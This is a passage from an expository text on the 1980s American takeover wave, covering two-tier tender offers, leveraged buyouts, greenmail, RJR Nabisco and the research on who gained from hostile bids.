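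It is doubtful that shareholders often accepted a worse offer. In a speech, *Two-Tier Tender Offers*, Joseph Grundfest (1987), then an SEC commissioner, cited an SEC study which found that hostile two-tier bids paid about as much on average as all-cash bids. Even the lower of the two prices averaged 45% more than the shares had fetched before the bid. In the four contests the study found between a two-tier bid and a more valuable all-cash bid, the all-cash bidder won three, and in the fourth the target's managers had protected the two-tier bidder.

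This suggests that a rival with a better offer can usually overcome the pressure. But four contests is a very small sample, and it can't show what happens when no rival appears and the company would otherwise stay independent.

Two-tier bids soon became rare. Grundfest counted 35 in 1982 and 1983, about a fifth of all tender offers. In 1985 and 1986 he counted only 11, about 3%, leaving out buyouts sponsored by managers. He attributed the decline to easier borrowing, which let bidders pay cash for all the shares, and to court decisions and new defences, including the poison pill.

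Managers had also begun to use the same pressure. In 1985 Mesa Petroleum, which owned 13% of Unocal, offered $54 a share in cash for another 37% and junk bonds for the rest. Unocal's board judged the bonds to be worth far less than $54, according to Quimbee's *Unocal Corporation v. Mesa Petroleum Co*. It responded with an offer to buy back 30% of the company's shares at $72. Grundfest reports that the remaining shares then fell to $28. A shareholder who sold 30% of a holding therefore averaged about $41 a share, while one who sold nothing had shares worth $28 each.

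### Letting the owners decide together

As Bebchuk and Hart (2001) explain in *Takeover Bids vs. Proxy Fights in Contests for Corporate Control*, each shareholder compares the bid with what the shares would be worth to a minority holder after it succeeds. Shareholders in the badly run company refuse $50 because their shares would then be worth $60, while those in Prentice's example rush to accept $75 because theirs would be worth only $50. They disregard what the shares would be worth if the bid failed, $40 and $80 respectively, because no small shareholder can decide whether it fails. Both are collective action problems. The owners agree on what they want and have enough votes to get it, but in a tender offer each of them decides alone.

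Bebchuk and Hart's remedy is to put the offer to a vote that binds everyone. If a majority approves, all shareholders sell on equal terms, and if not, none do. Nobody can be left as a minority shareholder, so they can vote solely on whether the bid is worth more than the alternative. Shareholders of the badly run company would approve the $50 bid, and those in Prentice's example would reject the $75 bid.

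Letting shareholders vote on a cash bid may work better than an ordinary proxy fight, because a dissident in a proxy fight has to convince shareholders that the new managers will be better, while a bidder with cash only has to offer more than the company is worth now. Even shareholders who know little about the company could vote sensibly by watching the share price. If a bidder offers $100 and the shares trade above that before the vote, better-informed investors evidently expect the company to be worth more on its own, and the others should vote no.

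A binding vote would weaken shareholders' bargaining power, because refusing to sell is also a way to push up the price. With such a vote, the shareholders of the $40 company would approve $41 as readily as $50 unless they expected someone to offer more. Bebchuk and Hart acknowledge that anyone who values this bargaining power might want to require a vote but let shareholders who disagree with the result keep their shares. Shareholders could then block a bad bid together, but the free-rider problem would remain.

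Bebchuk and Hart suggest getting a binding vote within existing law by letting bidders submit merger proposals directly to shareholders. This would end "the board's monopoly over the merger agenda", which boards still have in Delaware.

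## How raiders and leveraged buyouts worked in the 1980s

The bidder in the earlier example needs $5 billion. Before the 1980s hardly anyone could raise that much for a bid that the target's board opposed, so the managers of the largest companies were fairly safe even if their shares performed badly. In *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, the economist Michael Jensen counted only seven deals of more than $1 billion before 1980. There were 27 in 1986 alone.

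Nearly half of all major American companies received a takeover offer during the 1980s. In a typical year, managers contested between 20% and 40% of tender offers. Companies also replaced equity with debt. From 1984 to 1990, American nonfinancial companies retired over $500 billion more equity than they issued, or about 3% of the stock market's value each year. They did this by buying back their own shares, borrowing to buy other companies, or going private.

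Openly hostile bids were a small share of takeovers. Of about 3,300 takeovers in 1986, Jensen counted only 40 hostile tender offers, a record high. He thought the count was misleading because many managers agreed to a friendly deal only for fear of a hostile one. Some managers must have done so, but nobody knows how many.

### What put large companies within reach

Junk bonds did more than anything else to help raiders finance their bids. These are bonds rated below investment grade, and they paid three to five percentage points more than government bonds. Michael Milken of the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert pioneered their use to raise new capital (Jarrell 1992, *Takeovers and Leveraged Buyouts*). A bidder could offer bondholders a claim on the target's assets and cash flow, much as a home buyer borrows against the house, so a small company could bid for one many times its size.

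Outstanding junk bonds grew from $7 billion in 1970 to $125 billion in 1986, when they made up nearly a quarter of the corporate bond market. Still, Jensen dates their first use in a takeover bid to early 1984, and in 1986 they supplied less than a twelfth of the money spent on acquisitions. Their main effect was probably that managers of very large companies could no longer assume a hostile bidder would fail to raise the cash.

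The law had also become more permissive. According to Jarrell, the Reagan administration allowed mergers that earlier governments would have challenged, and in 1982 the Supreme Court struck down state laws against takeovers. Looser antitrust policy helped even raiders who owned no competing business, because the most likely buyer for a large oil company is another large oil company. Deregulation of industries such as broadcasting and transport gave bidders more reasons to reorganise companies.

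Many targets were conglomerates that had bought unrelated businesses in the 1960s. Bhide, in *The Causes and Consequences of Hostile Takeovers*, studied the contested tender offers of 1985 and 1986 and found that the bidder typically hoped to profit by selling the target's businesses separately. Suppose the company with a market value of $4 billion owns a food business, a chemicals business and a shipping line, for which specialised buyers would pay $6 billion in total. A raider can estimate that sum from published accounts. Working out how to run the shipping line more cheaply would take inside information, which a hostile target won't provide. (Bhide treats Carl Icahn's takeover of the airline TWA as an exception, because it did depend on cutting operating costs.)

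This changes Manne's account somewhat, because a raider can profit by finding better owners for a company's parts without being a better manager. It also raises a question about how reliable share prices are, since investors had mostly welcomed the purchases that created the conglomerates. Either circumstances had changed by the 1980s, or investors had misjudged the value of conglomerates at least once.

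Raiders also found shareholders more willing to sell. Individuals held 70% of American shares in 1970, 60% by 1980 and 48% by 1994, according to Chicago Booth's *The Evolution of U.S. Corporate Governance*. Pension funds and other institutions took their place. Fund managers wanted high returns, had little loyalty to directors, and could sell a large block in one transaction. Some also bought junk bonds or invested in buyout funds. An SEC study that Jensen cites found no link between rising institutional ownership and takeovers of particular companies. Perhaps institutions made the whole market more receptive to bids without making any one company more likely to be a target.

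### Free cash flow

In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, Jensen (1986) proposed a theory of why so many companies were worth taking over. He defined free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project that is worth more than it costs, allowing for the return investors require. A company that maximises its value pays this cash out. Managers would rather keep it, because a growing company gives them more power, tends to pay them more, and creates senior jobs for their subordinates. Spending the company's own cash also means they don't have to justify their plans to outside investors.

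Suppose the company in the example generates $600 million a year and has good uses for $200 million. If its managers put the other $400 million into projects worth only 70 cents on the dollar, they destroy $120 million of value a year. Investors who expected this to continue forever and discounted the losses at 10% would value the company at $1.2 billion less than it could be worth. Competitors won't necessarily stop the waste, since a company with a very profitable main business can afford it for decades.

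Managers who promised a permanent increase in the dividend could still cut it later. Jensen argued that debt makes the promise binding. If a company borrows and gives the proceeds to its shareholders, its managers must use future cash to pay the lenders, who can take the company to bankruptcy court if it misses a payment. He argued that debt is most useful in companies with plenty of cash and poor growth prospects. A fast-growing company with no cash to spare gains little, because it has to keep asking investors for money anyway.

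Ma and Shleifer (2025) observe that Berle and Means worried about self-dealing and looked mainly to the law to remedy it, whereas Jensen in 1986 worried about excessive growth and diversification and so relied on debt and takeovers.

Jensen's best evidence came from the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and 1979, which made the oil companies rich just as falling consumption left them with too much capacity. In 1984 the ten largest had cash flows of $48.5 billion. The companies kept exploring, although by one estimate each dollar spent on finding oil brought in only 60 to 90 cents of value. When an oil company announced that it would spend more on exploration, its shares tended to fall. Oil companies also diversified, as when Exxon bought a maker of office equipment and Mobil bought a retailer. Jensen ranked such acquisitions among the least successful of the decade.

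The wider evidence is less clear. Share prices rose by 14% on average over two days when companies offered to exchange debt for their common stock, and fell when they offered stock for debt. Jensen found that 29 of 32 such average price reactions matched his theory, and that taxes could not explain all of them. But outside the oil industry, investors welcomed announcements of higher capital spending, and he conceded that this was inconsistent with the theory. The economist Henri Servaes later found no sign that takeover targets in general had been investing too much.

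Managers can also be wasteful without being selfish. Family-controlled companies, whose owners could watch their managers closely, responded to the changes of the period in much the same way as companies with scattered shareholders, which suggests that many managers didn't know what to do. Debt would restrain these managers too, because the company must pay interest however much they believe in their projects.

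### A leveraged buyout of the $50 company

A leveraged buyout is the purchase of a company mostly with borrowed money that the company itself must repay. Suppose a buyout firm pays $50 a share, or $5 billion, for the company in the example. The firm and its partners put in $0.8 billion, and the firm borrows the other $4.2 billion through a shell company, which then merges with the target, leaving the target with the debt. That is $5.25 of debt per dollar of equity, the average ratio Jensen reports for buyouts of the time.

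The table shows what the owners have if they sell the business before repaying any debt. It leaves out interest and fees.

| Value of the business | Left for the owners after debt | Gain or loss on their $0.8 billion | Gain or loss if they had not borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | $1.8 billion | +125% | +20% |
| $5 billion | $0.8 billion | 0% | 0% |
| $4.5 billion | $0.3 billion | −62.5% | −10% |
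| $4 billion | Nothing | −100% | −20% |

In the last row, the company is worth what it was before the bid, so the owners have lost everything and the lenders are short by $0.2 billion. The lenders in effect bet that the company would improve, because they lent more than it was worth on the stock market under its old managers.

At an interest rate of 12%, the company owes its lenders $504 million a year. That leaves $96 million of its $600 million, so the managers can no longer waste $400 million. But the debt restricts good spending as well as waste, so they can't fund all $200 million of the good projects either. One solution is to sell a division and repay part of the debt. Jensen thought it could even be useful for a company to take on more debt than it could support in its existing form, because the resulting crisis would force managers to sell businesses that were worth more to someone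 else.

Borrowing also makes it cheaper to give managers a large stake. A tenth of the equity would cost $500 million if the owners had paid entirely with their own money, but it costs $80 million in the buyout. Steven Kaplan, whose research Chicago Booth summarises, found that chief executives' average stakes rose from 1.4% to 6.4% in buyouts. The buyout firm usually held most of the other shares and controlled a small board. Because the firm would receive much of the gain from any improvement, it had a strong reason to replace a manager who failed.

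In some deals the lenders could act quickly too. Investors bought "strips", which combined several kinds of risky debt with some equity. Each missed payment gave them new rights, such as seats on the board, so they could remove managers without the expense of a proxy fight. Because they held similar mixtures, they had less reason to quarrel over who should bear the losses.

### Pickens and Gulf Oil

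T. Boone Pickens ran Mesa Petroleum, a company far smaller than the ones he pursued. He complained that the officers of the big oil companies owned just 0.3% of their companies' shares and so didn't care about the share price. Time reported in 1985 that his staff spent months reading public documents to estimate the value of a target's American oil and gas reserves. Pickens then bought shares in secret, sending a broker up to $50 million at a time and referring to the target by a code name, such as "Barrel Cactus" for Gulf Oil.

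The fight for Gulf began in October 1983 and lasted six months. Pickens had raised $1.3 billion in credit from banks and partners, about a tenth of the price at which Gulf eventually sold. Texas Monthly's *Why Boone Can't Lose* says that he always meant to win control, but he didn't need control. According to *Impact on Corporate America*, a page on his website, Gulf offered to buy him out, but he held out for a deal that would pay every shareholder the same price. In March 1984 Gulf accepted a $13.2 billion offer from Standard Oil of California, now Chevron.

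Standard Oil paid $80 a share. Pickens and his partners had built a 9% stake at an average of $43, according to Financial Advisor's *T. Boone Pickens, Oilman Turned Raider Turned Trader, Dies at 91*. Fortune's *How Legendary Raider T. Boone Pickens Changed the Oil Business* (2019) puts their profit at $760 million, which at those prices implies a stake nearer 12%. Mesa made $404 million of that profit.

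Pickens therefore collected about an eighth of the rise from $43 to $80, and Gulf's other shareholders collected the rest without doing anything. Unlike Rockefeller at Standard Oil of Indiana, he didn't have to persuade a majority of shareholders, because a richer buyer appeared.

That buyer was a large oil company, in an industry that Jensen accused of wasting money on acquisitions. Jensen answered that the cash spent on buying Gulf went to Gulf's shareholders instead of into unprofitable wells. There was also a commercial case for the purchase, since The Harvard Crimson's *Trying for More* valued Gulf's reserves at $15.4 billion.

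### Greenmail

In greenmail, a company buys back a raider's shares, and nobody else's, at a premium to end the threat of a takeover. The raider often promises not to buy more shares or make a bid for some years. Suppose a raider has bought 5% of the company in the example at $40 a share, and the board buys the stake back at $50. The raider makes $50 million. The company has paid $250 million for shares worth $200 million, so each remaining share loses about 53 cents, or 1.3% of its value. The remaining shareholders may also have lost the chance to sell at $50.

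Buying back a large block of shares from a single holder used the company's money and left its managers in their jobs. In 68 such buybacks, the companies' shares fell by an average of 4.8% over two days. Jensen attributed the fall mainly to the fading prospect of a takeover premium.

Pickens made $89 million in 1984 when Phillips Petroleum bought back his stock. He had bid $60 a share and settled for about $53, and Time reported that traders who had expected to sell at the higher price lost some $100 million. Phillips still restructured. It exchanged $4.5 billion of new debt for about half of its shares, raised its dividend, cut capital spending and began to sell $2 billion of assets. Unocal also paid for its 1985 buyback with new debt. Both companies thus paid out cash as Jensen recommended, even though Pickens had failed to remove their managers.

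### Managers as buyers, and RJR Nabisco

Managers who saw what a raider would do with their company could also borrow the money and do it themselves. Jarrell describes the large buyouts of the late 1980s as a way for managers to "beat the hostile bidder to the punch". Leveraged buyouts grew from $1.2 billion in 1979 to $44.3 billion in 1986.

Managers who buy their own company have a conflict of interest, because they should get shareholders the highest price but want to pay the lowest. They also know more about the company than anyone else, and their own poor performance may be why the shares are cheap.

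F. Ross Johnson was chief executive of RJR Nabisco, which sold cigarettes and food. Tobacco companies fitted Jensen's theory well because they had falling demand and a lot of cash. In October 1988, according to Buyouts' *A Look Back At The Largest LBO Ever*, Johnson's group offered shareholders $75 a share, or $17 billion. The buyout firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts (KKR) countered with $90 a share. On 30 November the board sold the company to KKR for $109 a share, or about $25 billion.

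The auction raised the price by $34 a share, or roughly $7.7 billion for all the shareholders. They nearly missed much of that gain because, according to CNN Money (1989), Johnson and KKR came close to agreeing to buy the company together for $4 billion less than KKR finally paid. A case study, *RJR Nabisco*, credits the board with bidding rules that made collusion harder. The directors had also come to distrust Johnson. A newspaper report from that December, *Buy-out of biggest kind*, says they chose KKR even though the final offer from Johnson's group was $650 million higher.

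By the case study's estimate, RJR's cash flow would have to grow by at least 18% a year to justify the price KKR had paid. The new owners planned to sell $6 billion of food businesses within two years. Then the junk bond market collapsed, which nearly ruined RJR. According to Fortune's *The New Siege at RJR Nabisco*, KKR had to put in large sums of new capital, and it took the company public again in April 1991, far ahead of schedule. The money helped cut RJR's $29 billion debt by more than half.

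### Why the wave ended

Kaplan found that about a third of the buyouts completed after 1985 later defaulted. The profits of the early deals had attracted imitators, who bid up prices until the sellers received most of the expected gains. Robert Campeau paid $7.67 billion in 1988 for Federated Department Stores, which had been worth $4.25 billion at the start of that year. By 1992 Federated had produced about $5.85 billion in value, after adjusting for movements in the stock market. The business had become more valuable, but not by enough to pay for the deal, and Campeau went bust.

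In Browne and Rosengren (1987), *The Merger Boom*, Frank Haydu, an organiser of buyouts, warned that many companies acquired in leveraged buyouts would struggle to pay their debts if the economy turned down. Around 1990, junk bond investors retreated, banks cut their lending, and takeovers of all kinds fell steeply.

Boards also had stronger defences by then, above all the poison pill and new state laws. Jarrell thought these had sharply reduced hostile tender offers, because they forced a bidder to either win over the target's directors or replace them in a proxy fight.

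Credit recovered, and by the late 1990s companies were issuing junk bonds at the same rate as in the 1980s. Takeovers as a whole recovered too, but managers contested 15% or fewer of tender offers in the 1990s, and large buyouts of listed companies virtually disappeared. The credit collapse therefore explains why the takeover wave ended when it did, but not why hostile bids stayed rare after credit recovered, which takeover defences explain better.

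They were probably not the only explanation. Shares and options made up less than 20% of chief executives' pay in 1980 and almost 50% in 1994, so managers had more to gain from selling a company or reorganising it themselves. Kaplan argued that public companies had adopted the methods of the buyout firms, and that "we are all Henry Kravis now", referring to a founder of KKR. The two explanations work together, because a bidder facing a poison pill had to negotiate with the managers, and managers with a lot of options were more willing to negotiate.

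### The forecast of 1989

Jensen had expected a more drastic change, in which private companies with heavy debts and a few powerful owners would replace public companies where managers and shareholders fought over free cash flow. He wrote in "Eclipse of the Public Corporation" (Harvard Business Review, 1989) that the publicly held company "has outlived its usefulness in many sectors of the economy".

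Doidge, Kahle and colleagues (2018), in *Eclipse of the Public Corporation or Eclipse of the Public Markets?*, found that the number of American companies on the country's main exchanges rose from 5,895 in 1989 to 7,509 in 1997. It then fell by more than half, to 3,618 at the end of 2016.

The number of public companies eventually fell, as Jensen had predicted, but mainly because far fewer young companies were joining the stock market, rather than because of buyouts of wasteful old ones. New listings averaged 684 a year between 1995 and 2000, and only 179 a year between 2009 and 2016. Doidge and colleagues argue that public markets serve young companies badly when most of their value lies in research and other intangible assets. The average market value of the companies that remained had roughly tripled since 1997, after inflation.

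## Whether takeovers removed bad managers, and who gained

Manne expected bidders to pick out badly run companies, replace their managers and make the companies worth more. Economists have tested each part of this claim, mostly on American bids. They agree that the shareholders who sold did very well, but disagree about how often bad management prompted the bid and how much of their gains came from better management rather than from employees, taxpayers or the bidder's own shareholders.

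### How an event study works

Most estimates of who gained come from event studies. An event study compares a share's return around an announcement with the return it would probably have had otherwise. The researcher takes an earlier period and estimates how the share usually moves with the stock market:

expected return = *a* + *b* × market return

The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Averaging abnormal returns over many bids cancels out most of the unrelated news about each company.

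Suppose the shares in the earlier example normally rise and fall one for one with the market. A bidder offers $50, and the shares jump from $40 to $48 on a day when the market rises by 1%. The return is 20% and the abnormal return is 19%, worth $760 million to the company's shareholders. The price stays below $50 because the bid may fail. If the shares would go back to $40 after a failed bid, a price of $48 means investors put the chance of success at 80%.

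The bidder's gain is harder to measure. If investors expect a listed company worth $20 billion to make $100 million from a bid, its shares should rise by 0.5%, which is no more than they might move on an ordinary day. Leaks also make gains harder to measure, because they can move share prices before a bid is announced. Martin and McConnell (1991), in *Corporate Performance, Corporate Takeovers, and Management Turnover*, studied 253 successful tender offers made between 1958 and 1984. The targets' shares had an average abnormal return of 30% in the month of the announcement, but they had already gained 6% in the two months before it.

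A higher share price means investors expect shareholders to get more money. That money could come from better management, but it could also come from lower taxes, lower wages or higher prices for customers. Or the shares may have been underpriced before.

Investors can also misjudge a deal. *Hostile Takeovers in the 1980s* (Bhagat, Shleifer and Vishny, 1990) describes how Quaker Oats lost $165 million of market value when it announced it would buy Anderson Clayton. Quaker then sold all of Anderson Clayton except its Gaines dog food business. After subtracting the proceeds of these sales and Anderson Clayton's $240 million of cash, Quaker had in effect paid about $50 million for Gaines, having earlier offered $250 million for that business alone.

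Bhide objected that advocates of hostile takeovers were relying on event studies of friendly ones, while critics were relying on anecdotes.

### Gains to sellers and buyers

In 1983 Jensen and Richard Ruback reviewed the existing event studies. They found that target shareholders gained about 30% in successful tender offers and 20% in mergers, while bidders' shareholders gained about 4% in tender offers and nothing in mergers. By the 1980s, according to research that Bhagat and colleagues cite, the average bidder in a tender offer was losing a little.

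Bhagat and colleagues answered Bhide's objection by looking only at hostile bids. They studied all 62 contests from 1984 to 1986 in which the target's board at first opposed an offer of $50 million or more. Hostile bidders won 30 of them, white knights (buyers the board prefers to the hostile bidder) won 20, and 12 targets stayed independent.

Bidders' returns could be measured in only 30 cases. Their shareholders lost money in more than half of these, but the average loss was $15 million, compared with an average purchase price of $1.74 billion in the sample. This may overstate bidders' losses, because raiders usually bid through private companies, which have no share price to study. Target and bidder shareholders together gained in 27 of the 30 cases, so the sellers' gains did not come mainly from losses to bidders' shareholders.

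Investors clearly thought some bidders overpaid. Marriott's shareholders lost $162 million when the company bid for the Saga Corporation, more than the $148 million premium Saga's shareholders received. Other research by Shleifer and Vishny, with Randall Morck, supports the suspicion that managers made some of these deals to build empires. In a sample of mostly friendly deals, they found that bidders' shareholders were more likely to lose when the purchase served managers' aims, such as diversification or growth.

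The combined gains would answer the empire-building objection if share prices reliably reflected how well the assets would be run. In a comment published with the study by Bhagat and colleagues, the economist Lawrence Summers explained why they might not. The Metropolitan Museum's paintings would probably fetch more if sold one by one than the museum would as a whole, because each would go to the person who liked it most. A raider who breaks up a conglomerate likewise sells each division to the buyer most optimistic about its industry, who will pay the most but may not be the best at running it.

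### Which companies drew hostile bids

If takeovers discipline managers, badly run companies should attract more hostile bids than well-run ones. *Alternative Mechanisms for Corporate Control* (Morck, Shleifer and Vishny, 1988) tested this on 454 companies from the 1980 Fortune 500. Between 1981 and 1985, 40 of them changed hands after a bid that began as hostile, and 34 after a friendly one. Another 93 replaced all their top managers without a takeover.

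The study's main measure of performance was Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to what it would cost to replace its physical assets. Hostile targets had an average Q of 0.52 in 1980, meaning investors valued them at 52 cents for every dollar it would cost to replace those assets. Friendly targets averaged 0.77, and companies with neither a takeover nor a complete change of management averaged 0.93.

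A low Q can be a sign of bad management, but it can also mean that fewer people want what the company makes. Hostile targets were concentrated in industries with a low average Q. They also lagged their rivals, though not in share returns. The companies that replaced all their managers without a takeover lagged their rivals too, but their industries were healthy. Morck and colleagues concluded that boards can recognise and dismiss a manager who falls behind healthy competitors. When foreign competition or new technology hurts the whole industry, directors can't easily tell who is at fault, or they are reluctant to close plants and sell divisions, so an outsider may have to force the change.

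Mark Mitchell and Harold Mulherin reached a compatible result in 1996 when they studied 51 industries. They found that takeovers and restructurings in the 1980s clustered in industries that had suffered economic shocks, such as deregulation or a change in oil prices. A manager in one of these industries may have run the company in a way that had suited conditions before the shock.

British evidence fits less well with the view that hostile takeovers discipline bad managers. In 1996, Julian Franks and Colin Mayer found that successful hostile bidders replaced many of the target's directors, but they found little sign that the targets had performed poorly before the bid. They concluded that hostile takeovers were not correcting past failures. Boards seemed to resist because they disliked the bidder's plans for the company or wanted a higher price.

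Manne's defenders can reply that even a company with a good record may be poorly managed in his sense of the term. But this reply weakens his claim that the threat of a bid makes other managers perform better, because they have a reason to do so only if better performance makes a bid less likely.

The estimates from Morck and colleagues suggest that a company's performance affected its chance of a hostile takeover, but not by a large amount. A typical company had a 5.7% chance over the five years. If its Q relative to its industry fell from the median to the edge of the lowest quarter, the chance rose to 7.4%. A similar fall in the Q of the whole industry, which no single manager can do much about, raised the chance to 8.4%.

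Hostile bids may have been better at reaching managers whom boards could not control. The researchers identified companies where one person aged 60 or under alone held the top titles and signed the annual letter to shareholders. By one set of estimates, having such a boss cut the chance of a complete change of management without a takeover from 17.9% to 9.2%, and raised the chance of a hostile takeover from 6% to 11%. The rise in hostile takeovers could be due to chance when taken alone, but the difference between the two effects is statistically significant.

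Hostile bidders had less success with founding families. Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988), in *Characteristics of Targets of Hostile and Friendly Takeovers*, report that a member of the founding family was in top management at 24% of sample companies, but at only 10% of hostile targets. The figure was 40% at friendly targets, partly because founders often sell when they want to retire. Founding families often had large shareholdings, and those with smaller stakes may still have chosen the directors over many years.

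### Whether managers lost their jobs

Martin and McConnell studied 253 takeover targets. Before a bid, about 9.9% of them changed their top manager in an average year. In the roughly 14 months from the announcement to the first anniversary of the takeover, 41.9% did, and in the following year 19% did. In all, 141 of them, or 56%, changed their top manager within about two years. At the pre-bid rate, roughly a fifth would have.

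The companies that lost their top managers had generally done worse than their rivals. Their shares returned 15% less than those of other companies in the same industries over the nearly four years ending shortly before the bid. Companies that kept their top managers had roughly matched their industries. This is good evidence that buyers considered managers' records rather than installing their own people everywhere.

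Compared with the whole stock market, even the companies whose top managers left had performed about as well as expected, because the targets' industries had on average beaten the market. This is hard to reconcile with Morck and colleagues, who found hostile targets in troubled industries. But the samples are very different, because Martin and McConnell's goes back to 1958, includes friendly bids and isn't limited to the largest companies.

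More surprisingly, whether the bid was hostile made almost no difference. In the first period, 42.5% of hostile targets and 41.3% of friendly ones changed their top manager, and the two groups had performed about equally well beforehand. Managers may accept a friendly offer because they fear a hostile one, as Jensen argued. A board's resistance may also depend more on the price than on the quality of the managers. Either way, counting only hostile bids would miss many of the cases in which a buyer replaced a poorly performing manager.

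### Where the businesses went

Bidders usually don't report a target's results separately after a takeover, so Bhagat and colleagues used annual reports, regulatory filings and newspapers to trace what happened to each of their 62 targets over the next two to three years. Assets worth $69 billion changed hands.

| Who owned the assets two to three years later | Share of the $69 billion |
|---|---|
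| Companies in the same or a closely related business | 72% |
| Management buyout groups and investment firms | 15% |
| Other original bidders with no related business | 5.5% |
| Companies in unrelated businesses that bought them | 4.5% |
| Unidentified buyers, and buyers of headquarters and securities | 3% |

Nearly half of the assets in the top row got there through a resale. On average, buyers recovered 30% of the purchase price by selling parts of the target, and in 17 of the 62 contests they recovered at least half. Bhagat and colleagues saw raiders and buyout groups largely as brokers who broke up conglomerates and sold the pieces to companies that already ran similar businesses.

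These resales suggest that raiders profited more by finding buyers for the parts than by managing them better. Jensen's theory that takeovers stop wasteful investment fits only some of the contests. Cuts in investment looked important in just nine, three of which involved oil companies.

Companies that buy a related business may share a headquarters, a sales force or a factory with it, and may also face less competition. Summers showed how little market power it would take to justify a large premium. Suppose a company's customers become slightly less sensitive to price, so that a 1% price rise costs it 5% of its sales rather than 6%. By the standard formula, its most profitable markup rises from 16.7% to 20% of the price. If its profits were 10% of sales, they go up by about a third. Bhagat and colleagues thought efficiency mattered more than reduced competition, but acknowledged they had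 no data to separate the two.

### Profits and taxes after buyouts

Leveraged buyouts allow a cleaner comparison of performance before and after, because the company keeps its own accounts. Kaplan found that operating profits rose after buyouts, both in absolute terms and relative to the rest of the industry. Cash flow after investment also rose, but the companies had cut their investment, and the figures alone don't show whether they had cut waste or useful projects.

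Kaplan also estimated that tax savings were worth at least half the average premium in buyouts, and possibly more than all of it. Companies can deduct interest from their taxable profits but can't deduct dividends, so replacing equity with debt cuts their tax bill. Bhagat and colleagues assumed that each extra dollar of lasting debt saves about 20 cents of tax in present value. At that rate, the $4.2 billion borrowed in the buyout example would save $840 million in tax, compared with a premium of $1 billion.

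Most hostile takeovers produced smaller tax savings than this, because the new owners quickly sold divisions and repaid debt. Tax savings could account for at least a quarter of the premium in 19 of the 62 contests. Summers suspected that the true figure was higher, partly because the estimates left out the personal taxes that investors avoid when a company distributes cash by buying shares instead of paying dividends. The government was in effect paying whatever part of the shareholders' premium came from tax savings.

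### How much of the premium came from layoffs

Bhagat and colleagues searched newspapers and company documents and found mentions of layoffs at 28 of the 62 targets. They could count the jobs lost at 21 of them. The average was 1,262 jobs, or 5.7% of the workforce, and the total was under 30,000. White-collar staff were more likely to lose their jobs than blue-collar workers, often because the buyer didn't need a second headquarters.

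To compare the savings with the premium, the researchers assumed that dismissing a white-collar employee saved $50,000 a year after tax and dismissing a blue-collar worker saved $20,000. They discounted future savings at 10%. On these assumptions, layoffs explained about 11% of the average premium if the savings lasted five years, and 26% if they were permanent.

In a few cases, layoffs could explain nearly all of the takeover premium. After the boat maker Minstar bought AMF, it fired 350 of AMF's 400 senior managers and corporate staff. Five years of savings from these layoffs, calculated by the same method, were worth $66.5 million, compared with a premium of $74 million.

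The averages are sensitive to the assumptions. Summers argued that the savings from layoffs are nearly certain and that a discount rate close to 3% would be more suitable, which would raise the upper estimate from 26% of the premium to nearly 90%. But the calculation assumes the dismissed employees produced nothing. If they produced half of what they cost, the savings would be halved. The sources must also have missed some layoffs, especially at divisions the new owners had sold. Summers thought the savings in labour costs were substantially larger than the study suggested, but that the company also lost something useful when those employees left.

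### Broken promises

In 1988 Shleifer and Summers argued that part of the premium in hostile takeovers comes from breaking implicit promises. Some of a company's most useful arrangements are hard to write into a contract. Employees learn skills of little use elsewhere, and suppliers invest in equipment for a single customer, because they trust the company to treat them fairly later.

Suppose an employee produces $50,000 a year at age 30 but earns $40,000, on the understanding that the company will pay $50,000 at age 55, when the employee produces only $40,000. Breaking that promise would then save the company $10,000 a year. Managers who made the promise, or who value a reputation for keeping such promises, may be unwilling to break it. A bidder can buy the company, replace those managers and keep the savings.

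Shareholders gain when a company dismisses employees after a takeover, but the saving is at first only a transfer from those employees. The longer-term effect may be a loss, because younger employees who see the dismissals have less reason to trust the company. A dismissed employee may also lose far more in wages than the economy gains from moving that person to another job.

The best-known example was Carl Icahn's takeover of TWA. Shleifer and Summers calculated that the airline's wage cuts were worth more than the entire premium. Broader studies found smaller effects. Bhagat and colleagues report that Joshua Rosett attributed at most 9% of the premium to lower union wages. The figure rose to as much as 21% where the chief executive had changed, but most of Rosett's estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Another study found that new owners were more likely to take surplus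 money out of the pension fund after a hostile takeover than after a friendly one. Where this happened, it explained about 13% of the premium, but it happened in only a tenth of cases.

The layoffs counted by Bhagat and colleagues partly support the theory. Only 8 of the 62 targets had reported layoffs in the two years before the bid. Targets dismissed roughly 2% of their employees over the period studied, compared with about 0.5% at similar companies in the same industries. Hostile buyers closed or sold the headquarters in 10 of 30 takeovers, while white knights did so in none of 20.

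The companies that escaped takeover are harder to explain. Targets that stayed independent dismissed an average of 6.3% of their employees, while successful hostile bidders dismissed 0.9%, so a bid can lead to broken promises even when it fails. If managers had been protecting their employees out of loyalty, they stopped when their own jobs were threatened.

It is also hard to tell whether a payment keeps a promise or wastes money. Wages above what an employee now produces might be a delayed reward for earlier work, or a manager's way of buying a quiet life with shareholders' money. When economists discussed the study, Margaret Blair suggested that companies are most likely to break implicit contracts once these no longer make commercial sense, which is when honouring them becomes a misuse of free cash flow. Share prices can't be used to tell the two apart, because they rise by the same amount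 whether a company breaks a promise or cuts waste.

Based on the available estimates, broken promises probably explain less than half of the average premium, but most of it in a few deals. Shareholders received the premium whether the buyer had ended waste or broken a promise, so its size is a poor measure of how badly the old managers had performed.

### Payment and power

The 12 targets that stayed independent are a better test of whether a bid can give existing owners more influence, because shareholders who sold gave up their votes. These targets sold about as large a share of their assets as the companies that changed hands. Union Carbide sold $4.5 billion of assets and dismissed 4,000 white-collar employees after defeating a bid from GAF. Owners therefore got much of the restructuring that a bidder might have imposed, without having to organise a vote or sell their shares. However,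 managers were responding to the threat of a takeover, so the owners' new influence depended on a buyer still being able to bid.

After a successful bid, the new owner often replaced managers who had poor records. But concentrated ownership was often temporary. After two to three years, only about a fifth of the assets that had changed hands belonged to raiders, buyout groups or investment firms. Most of the rest had gone to large public companies, where the problem of scattered owners could return.

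## How the poison pill gave boards a veto

Tender offers let bidders buy votes from shareholders without asking the directors. In the mid-1980s boards found a way to stop them by issuing poison pills, which are rights that let every shareholder except a hostile buyer purchase new shares at a discount. These purchases dilute the buyer's stake. Shareholders remain free to sell, but hardly anyone can afford to buy more than a small stake unless the board first cancels the rights.

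### From dividend to dilution

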